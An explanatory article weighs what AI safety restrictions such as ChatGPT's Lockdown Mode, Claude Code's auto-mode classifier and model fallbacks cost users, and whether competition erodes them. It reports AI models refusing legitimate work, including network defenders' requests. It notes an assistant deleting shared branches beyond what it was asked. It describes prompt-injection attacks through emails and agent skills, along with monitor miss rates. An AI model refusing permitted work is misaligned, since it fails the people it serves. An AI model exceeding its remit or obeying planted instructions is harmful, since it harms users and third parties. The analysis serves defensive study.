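# What safety restrictions cost the users of a product, and whether competition loosens them

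## Safety restrictions in products and the argument that competition weakens them

A safety restriction is a limit that a maker builds into a product to prevent harm, by removing, delaying or filtering something the product could otherwise do. Web browsers block some code from running, phones block some apps, and AI chatbots decline some requests. Each limit also takes something away from the product's users, most of whom meant no harm and would not have been harmed without it. The maker therefore has to decide how much to restrict, for whom, and whether users may turn the limit off. Competition complicates this decision because some customers may move to a rival's product if it does more. A common worry in debates about AI is that this gradually weakens restrictions.

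### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that cuts most of the chatbot's connections to the outside world. It is a restrictive mode, a setting that applies several safety restrictions at once (the iPhone has one of the same name). OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, which are sold to organisations. On June 4 the company began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to the Business plans that firms set up themselves.

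With the mode on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so search results may be out of date or missing. Deep Research, which writes long reports from many sources, does not run. ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload them, and it may not show images from the web. Code that it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot reach the network. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as a user's email. This disables ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents too, according to Help Net Security's June article *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. The original list of disabled features included Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT operated a browser for the user, but OpenAI has since withdrawn Agent Mode for everyone. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* directs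 users to a successor named ChatGPT Work. The mode does not change memory, image generation or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

The reason for all this is prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, file or message to make an AI system follow a third party's instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an example that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The attacker sends an email that reads like a colleague's routine note about a restructuring. Its action items include instructions for any AI assistant processing the mailbox to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system" at a public web location. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails about a new employee process.

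The software developer Simon Willison says such thefts require three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison (2026) argues that the way to send data out is by far the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful. He welcomed Lockdown Mode because it blocks that route with fixed rules, whereas a clever enough attack could defeat a defence that relied on a second AI model's judgment. However, the planted text still reaches ChatGPT and can distort its answers. OpenAI also does not promise that no data will leak, and the remaining routes it lists include connected apps and undiscovered techniques.

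In February, OpenAI described the intended users of Lockdown Mode as a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and wrote that the mode "is not necessary for most users". Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said in June that the mode removes some functionality and that people at elevated risk should find the trade-off worthwhile. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* describes a greater effect, with ChatGPT losing "most of what makes its agent and research features useful". Usefulness cost is the general term for the value that users lose because of a restriction, whether in tasks not done, time spent or worse results.

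How much protection users get for the features they give up in Lockdown Mode depends on how likely an attack is, and OpenAI has changed how it describes that risk. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quoted a statement in an OpenAI FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". By December 2026, OpenAI had removed that sentence from its *Lockdown Mode* help page, where it now calls prompt injection "a known security risk". Neither phrase gives a number for the risk, which a user deciding whether to use the mode would want. Willison inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT on its ordinary settings must lack robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI calls prompt injection a long-term challenge and compares it to online scams.

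Together with the mode, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which warn users about a feature without disabling it. A developer who lets Codex use the internet, for example, sees the label next to an explanation of what changes and what could go wrong. The labels also covered features in ChatGPT and in Atlas, a browser that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, according to its notice *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, labelled features are optional early access and fall outside the company's standard warranties, so a user who turns one on takes over part of the risk. OpenAI plans to drop a label once it judges that better safeguards have reduced the danger enough for general use. An outsider cannot tell from a label's removal alone whether the danger shrank or the company wanted more people to use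 the feature, and the same is true when a company loosens an actual restriction.

### Five kinds of restriction

The most direct kind of restriction removes a feature. ChatGPT Work has a "cloud browser" that can look up restaurant tables or flights on public websites, but it will not sign in to a site or make a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. If a task needs either, the browser stops. Users at least know what they have lost, because they can see where it stopped.

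Other restrictions require a person's approval before the product acts. OpenAI often designs its agents (AI systems that take actions for a user) to wait for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*. The user keeps the feature but has to review each request. The protection depends on how carefully the user reads the confirmation prompt, which is a particular weakness in coding assistants. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has made what it calls auto mode the default in its coding assistant, Claude Code, on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as Willison noted.

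A third approach is to filter content, usually with a classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether to block a request, an answer or an action. OpenAI runs automated monitors that scan for prompt injections and block them in real time. A filter can block something harmless (a false positive) or let something harmful through (a false negative). OpenAI concedes that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss well-developed prompt injections, because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. It therefore argues for limiting what an agent can do even after an attacker has fooled it. Lockdown Mode applies this reasoning fully and does not try to tell good requests from bad, so for a user who is never attacked, everything it blocks is a false positive.

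Fallback is gentler than refusal. When a classifier flags a request, the seller sends it to a less capable model. For example, if a biology student asks how a certain virus enters human cells, a classifier meant to catch would-be weapon makers might flag the question, and an older model would answer it correctly but in less detail. The student may never learn that a better answer was available, so the loss of usefulness is hard for the student to notice and for others to measure.

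Finally, a seller can reserve a capability for vetted users through trusted access, which loosens restrictions for people whose identity or profession the seller has checked. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, laboratories at US universities can apply for up to 30 free ChatGPT seats for as long as a year, but they can use the model only after OpenAI approves the lab. This delays applicants and excludes legitimate researchers who do not qualify or never apply. Sellers also combine different kinds of restrictions. OpenAI tells customers who have passed its checks for cybersecurity models to still pause high-risk actions for human approval.

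### Who decides, and who is protected

An opt-in restriction applies only to people who switch it on, a default restriction applies to everyone who leaves the settings alone, and a mandatory restriction applies whatever the user prefers. The cloud browser's refusal to make payments is mandatory. OpenAI used a default restriction in September 2026 when it introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. They were off for Enterprise customers unless the customer turned them on.

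The same restriction can be optional for one person and mandatory for another. The owner of a personal account can choose whether to turn on Lockdown Mode and can suspend it for a single chat. In a company's workspace, an administrator can assign employees to a Lockdown Mode role. If an employee also holds another role that permits a blocked feature, the feature stays blocked until a workspace owner removes the employee from the Lockdown role. The mode is mandatory for that employee, and someone else weighed its drawbacks.

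Uptake is the share of a stated group of users who have a restriction switched on, and how to interpret it depends on who switched the restriction on. High uptake among employees may reflect only what their employers want. High uptake of a default may mean that few people open the settings menu. Uptake comes close to measuring users' choices only when the restriction is opt-in, and even then it leaves out everyone who never heard of the setting.

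Restrictions also differ in whom they protect. Lockdown Mode chiefly protects the user, whose own data would leak, although in the 2025 attack the stolen name and address belonged to an employee who had no say over the mailbox owner's settings. Limits on hacking tools, or on sexual images of real people, chiefly protect others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses intimate imagery made without consent as its example of a market failure, because the harm to victims is not included in the cost of developing the product. Someone who turns off Lockdown Mode mostly risks their own secrets, but someone who moves to an image generator with weaker filters gives up no protection, because the filters were there for other people. A seller that considers only its customers' wishes will therefore overlook the people shown in the images.

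### The erosion argument

Market pressure is the gain or loss of customers that a seller expects from changing a restriction, given what rivals offer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one form of it, in which a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* made the broader claim that AI companies were loosening safeguards "in the race to be first". Its main example was Anthropic, which had just narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a model that could cause a catastrophe. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives".

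Anthropic's change concerned when a company develops and releases a model. The restrictions that customers meet inside a finished product are a separate matter, and a company could rush a model out behind strict filters, or take its time and then ship with loose ones. Applied to products, the claim that competition erodes restrictions rests on four premises:

1. Restrictions take away usefulness that users notice.
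2. Most users would give up the protection to get that usefulness back.
3. Enough customers would leave for a looser rival to hurt the seller.
4. The seller then loosens its restrictions in a way that lowers protection.

The argument depends on all of these steps, and any one could fail while the others hold. The student whose question went to an older model may not notice. An executive may badly miss Deep Research and still keep Lockdown Mode on. An office worker may resent a restriction but keep using the software because the employer chose it and the team's files are in it. A seller that is losing customers might retrain its classifier to block fewer harmless requests while catching just as many harmful ones. That would be loosening but not erosion, which is loosening that lowers protection.

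The third premise barely applies to opt-in modes, because a ChatGPT user who tires of Lockdown Mode can turn it off in the settings instead of switching to a rival product. The pressure to leave should be strongest where a restriction is mandatory or is a default that users cannot easily find or change.

A seller may also loosen its restrictions before it loses any customers. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote, in an update to its framework for managing severe risks, that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The policy depends on a rival's conduct and does not mention lost sales. In the last condition, OpenAI promises that the fourth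 premise will not come true.

The opposing view is that safety attracts buyers. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, a policy paper, suggests that firms with stronger commitments to users' welfare may win over safety-conscious customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses an economic model of everyday, non-catastrophic errors to show that competing firms which build on the same AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. On this view, sellers start out too strict, and most loosening happens as they learn which blocks stopped only harmless requests and remove them.

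## What a restriction costs users and what it buys them

To judge whether a seller weakened protection by loosening a restriction, an outsider needs to know what the restriction cost its users and how much harm it prevented. Both quantities are hard to observe, so it helps to define them exactly.

### The four parts of the cost

The usefulness cost of a restriction is a sum:

$$C = I + T + B + A$$

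Here $I$ is the value of tasks that the restriction makes impossible, $T$ is the value of the time users spend on approval prompts and workarounds, $B$ is the value they lose when the restriction blocks harmless requests, and $A$ is the value of tasks they stop attempting. Each term compares the restricted product with the same product without the restriction, for a stated group of users over a stated period. The unit can be hours or money.

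Each task counts once, by how much the user loses with her best remaining option. Suppose an analyst used ChatGPT's Deep Research for two reports a week, saving three hours on each, and then turned on Lockdown Mode. If she gives up the reports, she loses six hours a week, which count under $I$. If she can get equally good reports by collecting and uploading the sources herself, which takes an hour per report, she loses two hours a week, which count under $T$ instead.

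The time users spend on prompts adds up quickly when a coding assistant asks before each change. *Aegis OS* (2026), which proposes a system that asks less often, simulated 50 coding tasks totalling 1,500 actions. Asking before every change produced 860 prompts and a modelled wait of 71.7 minutes, while asking once at the end of each task produced 50 prompts and 4.2 minutes. Both waits work out to five seconds per prompt, so they restate the prompt counts and don't measure how long real people took. They also leave out the need for the developer to stay at the desk, which may be the larger loss. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that with the assistant's cautious original settings "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

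A user can also lose only part of the value of a harmless request, for instance when a weaker model answers it. The loss is then $B = \sum_i s_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value of a full answer to request $i$ and $s_i$ is the share of it that the user loses (1 for an outright refusal). Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared each of four open models with a copy whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. They asked harmless questions that sound dangerous and had another model pick the more helpful answer. On two of their three question sets, refusals explained little of the loss. The rest was partial loss, from answers that were less practical, less complete or less accurate. However, they measured how often the judging model preferred the unrestricted answer, not how much better that answer was.

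The last part, $A$, does not appear in a seller's logs. A biology student who gets three refusals may stop asking. The seller then records fewer blocks, but the student's loss has only moved from $B$ to $A$.

What the restriction buys is the harm it prevents:

$$H = N_d\,(1-m)\,h$$

Here $N_d$ is the number of dangerous actions that would otherwise go ahead, $m$ is the share of them that the restriction misses, and $h$ is the average harm each would do. A restriction that protects its own users is worth having for them when the harm it prevents, $H$, exceeds the burden it puts on them, $C$. When a restriction protects other people, as filters on sexual images do, users can bear all of $C$ and receive almost none of $H$.

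### Alignment tax, computing cost and price

AI researchers more often write about the alignment tax, which is the capability a model loses when its developer trains it to be safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two test scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

$\Phi$ is the score on a general set of tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that one should measure the tax at a fixed level of safety, because otherwise a low tax could just mean that the training made the model little safer.

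A restriction withholds something the product can still do, so the seller can restore it by lifting the restriction, but no setting brings back a skill the model has lost. Even when training itself produces the refusals, the model can keep the underlying skill. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge and found that refusals of sensitive questions rose with safety training, while the accuracy of the answers the models still gave did not fall. People who asked those questions got less help, although the models had not lost the knowledge. The paper calls the extra refusals a "safety tax", but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the same phrase for lost capability together with the difficulty of adopting a technique, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques for which both are low.

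The computing a restriction requires and the price users pay for it are both separate from the usefulness they lose. The automated checker in Claude Code does a little extra computing for each action. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic stopped charging its Pro, Max and Team subscribers for this in August 2026. The amount of computing stayed the same, and so did the loss of usefulness, because the computing reduces usefulness only by making users wait.

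### Why one threshold trades two errors

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may be mistakes even when the false-positive rate is 1%, because that rate is a share of harmless actions, not of blocks.

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each action looks and blocks everything above a threshold. The scores of harmless and dangerous actions overlap. Deleting an old branch of a code project, for example, may be routine tidying or may destroy a colleague's work. Raising the threshold allows more harmless actions but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it blocks more of both. Moving the threshold therefore cannot reduce both the number of harmless actions blocked and the number of dangerous actions allowed.

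Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. The expected loss in a session is

$$L = N_h\,f\,c_f + N_d\,m\,c_m$$

where $N_h$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of harmless and dangerous actions, $f$ and $m$ are the false-positive and false-negative rates, $c_f$ is the cost of one false block and $c_m$ is the harm of one miss.

### The two stages of auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives figures for this formula. In auto mode, a classifier handles the approvals that Claude Code would otherwise request from the user. It is meant to catch cases like one in Anthropic's incident log, in which a user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches" and it deleted branches on the shared server. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, but most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

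The first stage immediately answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before deciding. The action goes ahead if either stage clears it.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | False blocks per 200 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 17 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 0.8 |

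The last column is multiplied out for an assumed session of 200 harmless actions that resemble Anthropic's test traffic. After a false block, the assistant usually has to retry once, looking for another way to do the job, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops and hands over to the user. An average session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions with stage one alone, compared with 5,000 with both stages.

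The second stage reviews only actions the first has flagged, so it can release actions but can't block any others. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that stage one had flagged, and about 11% of the dangerous ones. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If a false block wastes a minute and one session in a hundred contains a dangerous action, the second stage saves about 16 minutes per session and lets through one extra dangerous action in roughly 960 sessions. It therefore saves time overall unless the average miss sets users back more than about 260 hours of work. If one session in ten contains a dangerous action, the break-even point drops to 26 hours, and a wiped production database could easily set them back more than that.

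The false-positive rate in the table comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, but the false-negative rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The 17% false-negative rate represents nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the miss rate rose from 1.8% with one stage to 5.7% with two.

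Outside tests on deliberately ambiguous requests produced much worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission went ahead, and that auto mode blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested a later version and measured 54% and 37% for the same two rates. Across the three coding assistants in that study, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the assistant had looked up, such as a rule against deleting other people's files, so a checker could only have guessed at them. These tests therefore measure something different from Anthropic's 52 cases, and an error rate means little unless the reader knows which actions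 the test counted as forbidden.

### Three kinds of loosening

A seller that wants to block fewer harmless actions can move the threshold, build a better classifier, or narrow its rules. Moving the threshold reduces protection somewhat, while a better classifier need not reduce it at all. Narrowing the rules reduces protection only if the newly allowed actions do harm.

A real change can both improve a classifier and make its setting more permissive. Auto mode's second stage appears to be a better classifier running at a more permissive setting. Adding it raised the miss rate, but the two stages together missed only 17% of dangerous actions. By a rough estimate, stage one alone would have missed about 40% if it had been tuned to block only 0.4% of harmless actions. This estimate uses the textbook assumption that harmless and dangerous scores follow bell curves of equal width.

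Classifiers often improve because they get more information or keep more of it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent is about to send two messages to an outside service. A detector puts the probability that the first contains company secrets at 0.45 and the second at 0.25. A monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.50 lets both through. But if the two events are independent, the chance that at least one message contains secrets is $1 - 0.55 \times 0.75$, or about 59%, so a monitor that combines the probabilities before applying the same threshold blocks the transfer.

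Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying which objects the assistant could touch, then had Claude Code's checker judge the same recorded actions again. Misses fell from 67% to 8% and false blocks from 42% to 2%. This is a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. They also replaced the checker's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused to judge any of the cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

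Narrowed rules can be harder to recognise, because they change what the error rates measure. A classifier might face 100 forbidden actions, of which 60 are attempts to send secrets out and 40 are deletions on a shared server. If it stops 55 of the attempts and 28 of the deletions, it misses 17%. If the seller then permits the deletions, the published miss rate drops to 5 in 60, or about 8%. The classifier has not changed, but the 28 deletions it used to stop now go ahead.

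Telling these changes apart requires the text of the rules and both error rates, measured before and after on the same test set with the same labels.

| Change | Harmless actions blocked | Forbidden actions missed | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Fewer | More | Same |
| Better classifier | Fewer | No more than before | Same |
| Narrower rules | About the same, by the old labels | More, by the old labels | Different |

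When a rule is narrowed, someone also has to judge whether the newly permitted actions do harm, because error rates don't measure that. Users can at least compare auto mode's rules across versions easily, since one command prints the full default list. Small test sets also make error rates hard to compare. Yang and colleagues report that Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions in three separate runs, so a difference of a few misses may be chance.

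Companies tend to publish only part of this evidence. In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that auto mode's miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after engineers gave the classifier more context. The extra context suggests that the classifier improved, but a stricter threshold would also have lowered the miss rate, and the announcement includes no new false-positive rate that would rule this out.

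The most common evidence, a count of blocks, is weaker still. That count equals $N_h f + N_d(1-m)$, the false blocks plus the correct ones, and when danger is rare it consists mostly of false blocks. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier with auto mode's two-stage rates makes about 40 false blocks and 8 correct ones. Doubling its miss rate to 34% would lower the total from about 48 blocks to 47, too small a change to notice. The count can also fall when the classifier has not changed, because the assistant may propose fewer dangerous actions or users may have given up asking. When Yang and colleagues reran 384 tasks with the permitted scope spelled out, they saw no forbidden proposals. Outsiders face the same difficulty interpreting the count whenever a company changes its filters, as Anthropic did in 2026 with the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.

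A low denial count, like a falling one, doesn't prove that a classifier blocks dangerous actions without hindering legitimate work. The payroll company Gusto had a classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But all of those denials could have been false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, sessions with 26 harmless actions each would produce a denial about 10% of the time.

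### Hard cases for the definition

Someone who has never used Deep Research and never would loses nothing when Lockdown Mode disables it, so a count of disabled features overstates the loss for many users. But a person who would have discovered the feature next month does lose something, and that loss falls under $A$. Asking people what they miss will not reveal it, because they never had the feature. To measure it, one would have to lift the restriction for some randomly chosen users and see what they start doing.

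An approval prompt that everyone accepts blocks nothing, so users lose only time. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, but that rate alone does not show whether they would stop a dangerous command. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them all. To find out whether users would stop a dangerous command, someone has to show them one.

Some restrictions hinder one profession almost exclusively. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests to AI models from student teams defending computer networks in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, including by giving evasive or watered-down answers. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them) and zero for reading logs. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said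 they were authorised, against 11.6% of the others, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. When the researchers removed the claim from those requests, the rate dropped to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current products.

If such defenders sent 1% of all requests, their refusals would add about 0.12 percentage points to a seller's overall refusal rate. An average over all users would hide the problem almost completely, so the formula needs a stated group. Yoon and colleagues found that speakers of the five other languages they tested generally lost more usefulness from safety training than English speakers did, and were often less protected by it. The formula also counts only losses to users. If refusals slow down a hospital's security team and patients' records leak as a result, $C$ does not include the patients' losses.

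### When a company would not deploy the product without the restriction

The formula compares a restricted product with the same product unrestricted, but some buyers would never accept the unrestricted one. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues from this that safety and utility "are not opposed along the operationally relevant range". A bank will not let an AI agent move money if nothing limits what the agent can do, so an unlimited agent's abilities are of no use to it. Limits that rule out the worst failures let the bank deploy the agent and get more use from AI than before.

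An agent's usefulness to a company can be written as $U = d \times u$, where $d$ is the share of the company's possible uses for which it will deploy the agent and $u$ is how well the agent performs in each. Restrictions lower $u$ and may raise $d$. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that stops planted text from redirecting an agent's data, as evidence that the loss in $u$ can be small. An agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with CaMeL and 84% without it. On those figures, $d$ has to grow by only about 9% to make up the difference, for example from eleven permitted uses to twelve.

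However, no evidence from a deployed system supports the claim. Tallam proposes measuring $d$ under the name "deployment enablement" and puts it near zero for unrestricted agents in regulated work, but neither the paper nor Anthropic's customer stories include such a measurement. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tiring of prompts and were increasingly inclined to switch off all checks, so the company had already deployed the assistant before that.

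The claim also applies only to buyers who would otherwise hold back. Many individual developers don't, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. For those users $d$ is already 1, and a restriction can only lower $u$, whatever harm it prevents. Even at the bank, the argument supports only the restrictions that got the agent approved. Any further limit has to be worth the usefulness it takes away, and Tallam accepts that a policy which sends too many actions to a human will make the agent less useful.

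The first premise of the erosion argument needs amending for companies that do hold back. Their employees may notice and resent what a restriction takes away, but the company, as the buyer, gains from it and might cancel the contract if the seller removed it. However, the company is won over by confidence that the agent is safe, so a restriction that satisfied the compliance department but stopped few attacks would raise $d$ just as much as one that worked.

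## How the cost has been measured in AI products

The most direct way to measure how much safety restrictions reduce an AI model's usefulness is to give the model the same tasks with and without them. Outsiders can rarely do this, because they cannot switch off a seller's filters. Anthropic can, and it also offers one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, have identical weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from the safeguards or from chance.

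### Fable 5.1 against Mythos 5.1

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests AI agents that type commands into a computer on 66 hard tasks, such as running physics simulations, writing formal proofs and speeding up code for graphics chips. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of its attempts and Fable 5.1 in 55.8%. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" stepped in. paddo counts all 5.1 percentage points as a loss on harmless work because none of the listed subjects is cybersecurity. This is an inference, since a task in any of those subjects could include a step that looks like hacking. The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic has since improved the safeguards, in which case users now lose less.

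Anthropic gives each score a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The blogger concludes that the gap between the scores is real, but the gap is less certain than either score. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0 to 10 points. The safeguards probably did lower the score, but the test gives only a rough estimate of how much.

The size of such a gap also depends on what happens after a block. It can be written as

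$$\text{gap} = r\,(a - b)$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts in which a safeguard steps in, $a$ is the success rate the unrestricted model would have had on those attempts, and $b$ is the success rate after the safeguard steps in. If a weaker model takes over, $b$ may be nearly as high as $a$. If the tester scores every blocked attempt as a failure, $b$ is zero.

How testers score attempts interrupted by a safeguard makes a large difference for the previous pair of models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On an older version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). The benchmark site LLM Stats reports that a safeguard stepped in during 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, after which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the job. Spread over those attempts, the 3.7-point gap means that each became about 18 percentage points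 less likely to succeed. If the testers had scored all of those attempts as failures, and Mythos 5 had done as well on them as on the rest, Fable 5 would have scored about 70%, and the gap would have been about 18 points, five times as large.

Opus 4.8 on its own scored 82.7% on that test, 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If it had trailed by the same margin on the flagged attempts, the gap would have been about 1 point rather than 3.7. The filter may have flagged tasks more often where Mythos 5 had its largest lead, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse because it took over work that another model had half finished. Some of the difference could also be due to chance.

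Each way of scoring matches what some users experienced. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter The Batch, says that Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically. Developers who reached Fable 5 through the API, which connects a model to other software, got a refusal unless they had set up the fallback themselves, so a zero was accurate for those who hadn't. Anthropic has also published scores that count blocked tasks as failures. paddo quotes its statement that it did so on two other tests, OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) and AutomationBench (business workflows).

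The testing company Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and one with refusals scored as failures. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with the fallback to 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Refusals must have affected at least 37.6% of those questions, since every lost point is a question that Opus 4.8 had answered correctly. The overall index therefore gives little indication of how differently refusals would affect a scientist and an accountant.

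Testers who have only the restricted product can be misled if they compare its results on flagged and unflagged tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of the flagged tasks, which Opus 4.8 took over. The 5.2-point difference doesn't measure the cost of the safeguards, because the two groups contained different tasks, and the flagged ones may have been harder or easier to begin with. Measuring the cost would have required running Mythos 5 on the flagged tasks, but independent testers had no access to it.

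The formula also implies that if models improve ($a$ rises) while the fallback model stays the same, users lose more from each block. A seller could then block fewer requests and still leave its users with a larger total loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gap between the restricted and unrestricted versions was about 3 points for the older pair (42% and 45%) and about 5 for the newer pair, but this increase is small enough to be chance.

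Tests of task success also don't measure how a fallback affects safety. Opus 4.8 is easier to fool with planted instructions than the model it stands in for. In one of the prompt injection tests that paddo describes, 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model, and all the successful attacks were among those requests. None of the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself led to a successful attack. Part of this difference may arise because the filter passes on the requests that look most dangerous. The test also used deliberate attacks, so the fallback rate was far higher than ordinary users would see. Still, Anthropic found in a broader test of behaviour that fallbacks made the product slightly worse on several measures. The harm that a filter prevents in cybersecurity therefore has to be weighed against some harm that it allows elsewhere, as well as the tasks that fail because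 of it.

### Adding a guardrail to an agent

Researchers outside the AI companies cannot remove a product's filters, but they can add one of their own and measure what changes. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent uses to do a particular job. A skill for editing Word documents, for instance, contains instructions for unpacking the file, changing it and repacking it. An attacker can add an instruction to run a "backup" script that sends the document to a stranger's server.

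SkillGuard requires every skill to list the permissions it needs, such as reading files. Before the agent acts, the guardrail determines which permissions the action requires and checks them against the list. SkillGuard blocks the backup script because the script needs permission to send data to the web, which is not on the Word skill's list. It would also block a legitimate step if the permission that step needed was missing from the list.

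The researchers took 50 skills from SkillInject, a public test set that pairs safe skills with versions containing planted attacks, and ran them on three coding agents. This table gives the results for attacks written to blend in with the skill's ordinary instructions:

| Agent | Tasks completed without SkillGuard | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without | Successful attacks with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
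| Gemini CLI | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Codex CLI | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Claude Code | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| All three | 108 of 124 | 100 of 124 | 53 of 150 | 31 of 150 |

Overall, task success fell 6.5 points, from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole loss came from Codex CLI, which completed eight fewer tasks, while the other two agents completed as many as before. If the runs were independent, chance could explain the overall drop, but probably not the drop for Codex CLI alone. Twelve fewer attacks succeeded against Gemini CLI, which completed as many tasks as before, so a guardrail can reduce successful attacks without reducing task success.

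Several design choices affect what these numbers mean. Every run in the table contained an attack, whereas most real runs contain none, so the study's task figures cannot separate the guardrail's effect on ordinary runs from its effect during an attack. The researchers also approved every declared permission automatically. A real user would have had to answer some of those requests, so the time spent on prompts ($T$ in the formula for usefulness cost) is missing. The researchers wrote the permission lists themselves, after inspecting the skills and in some cases running them. A skill's own author might write a careless list, which would block more legitimate work if it were too short and stop fewer attacks if it were too long.

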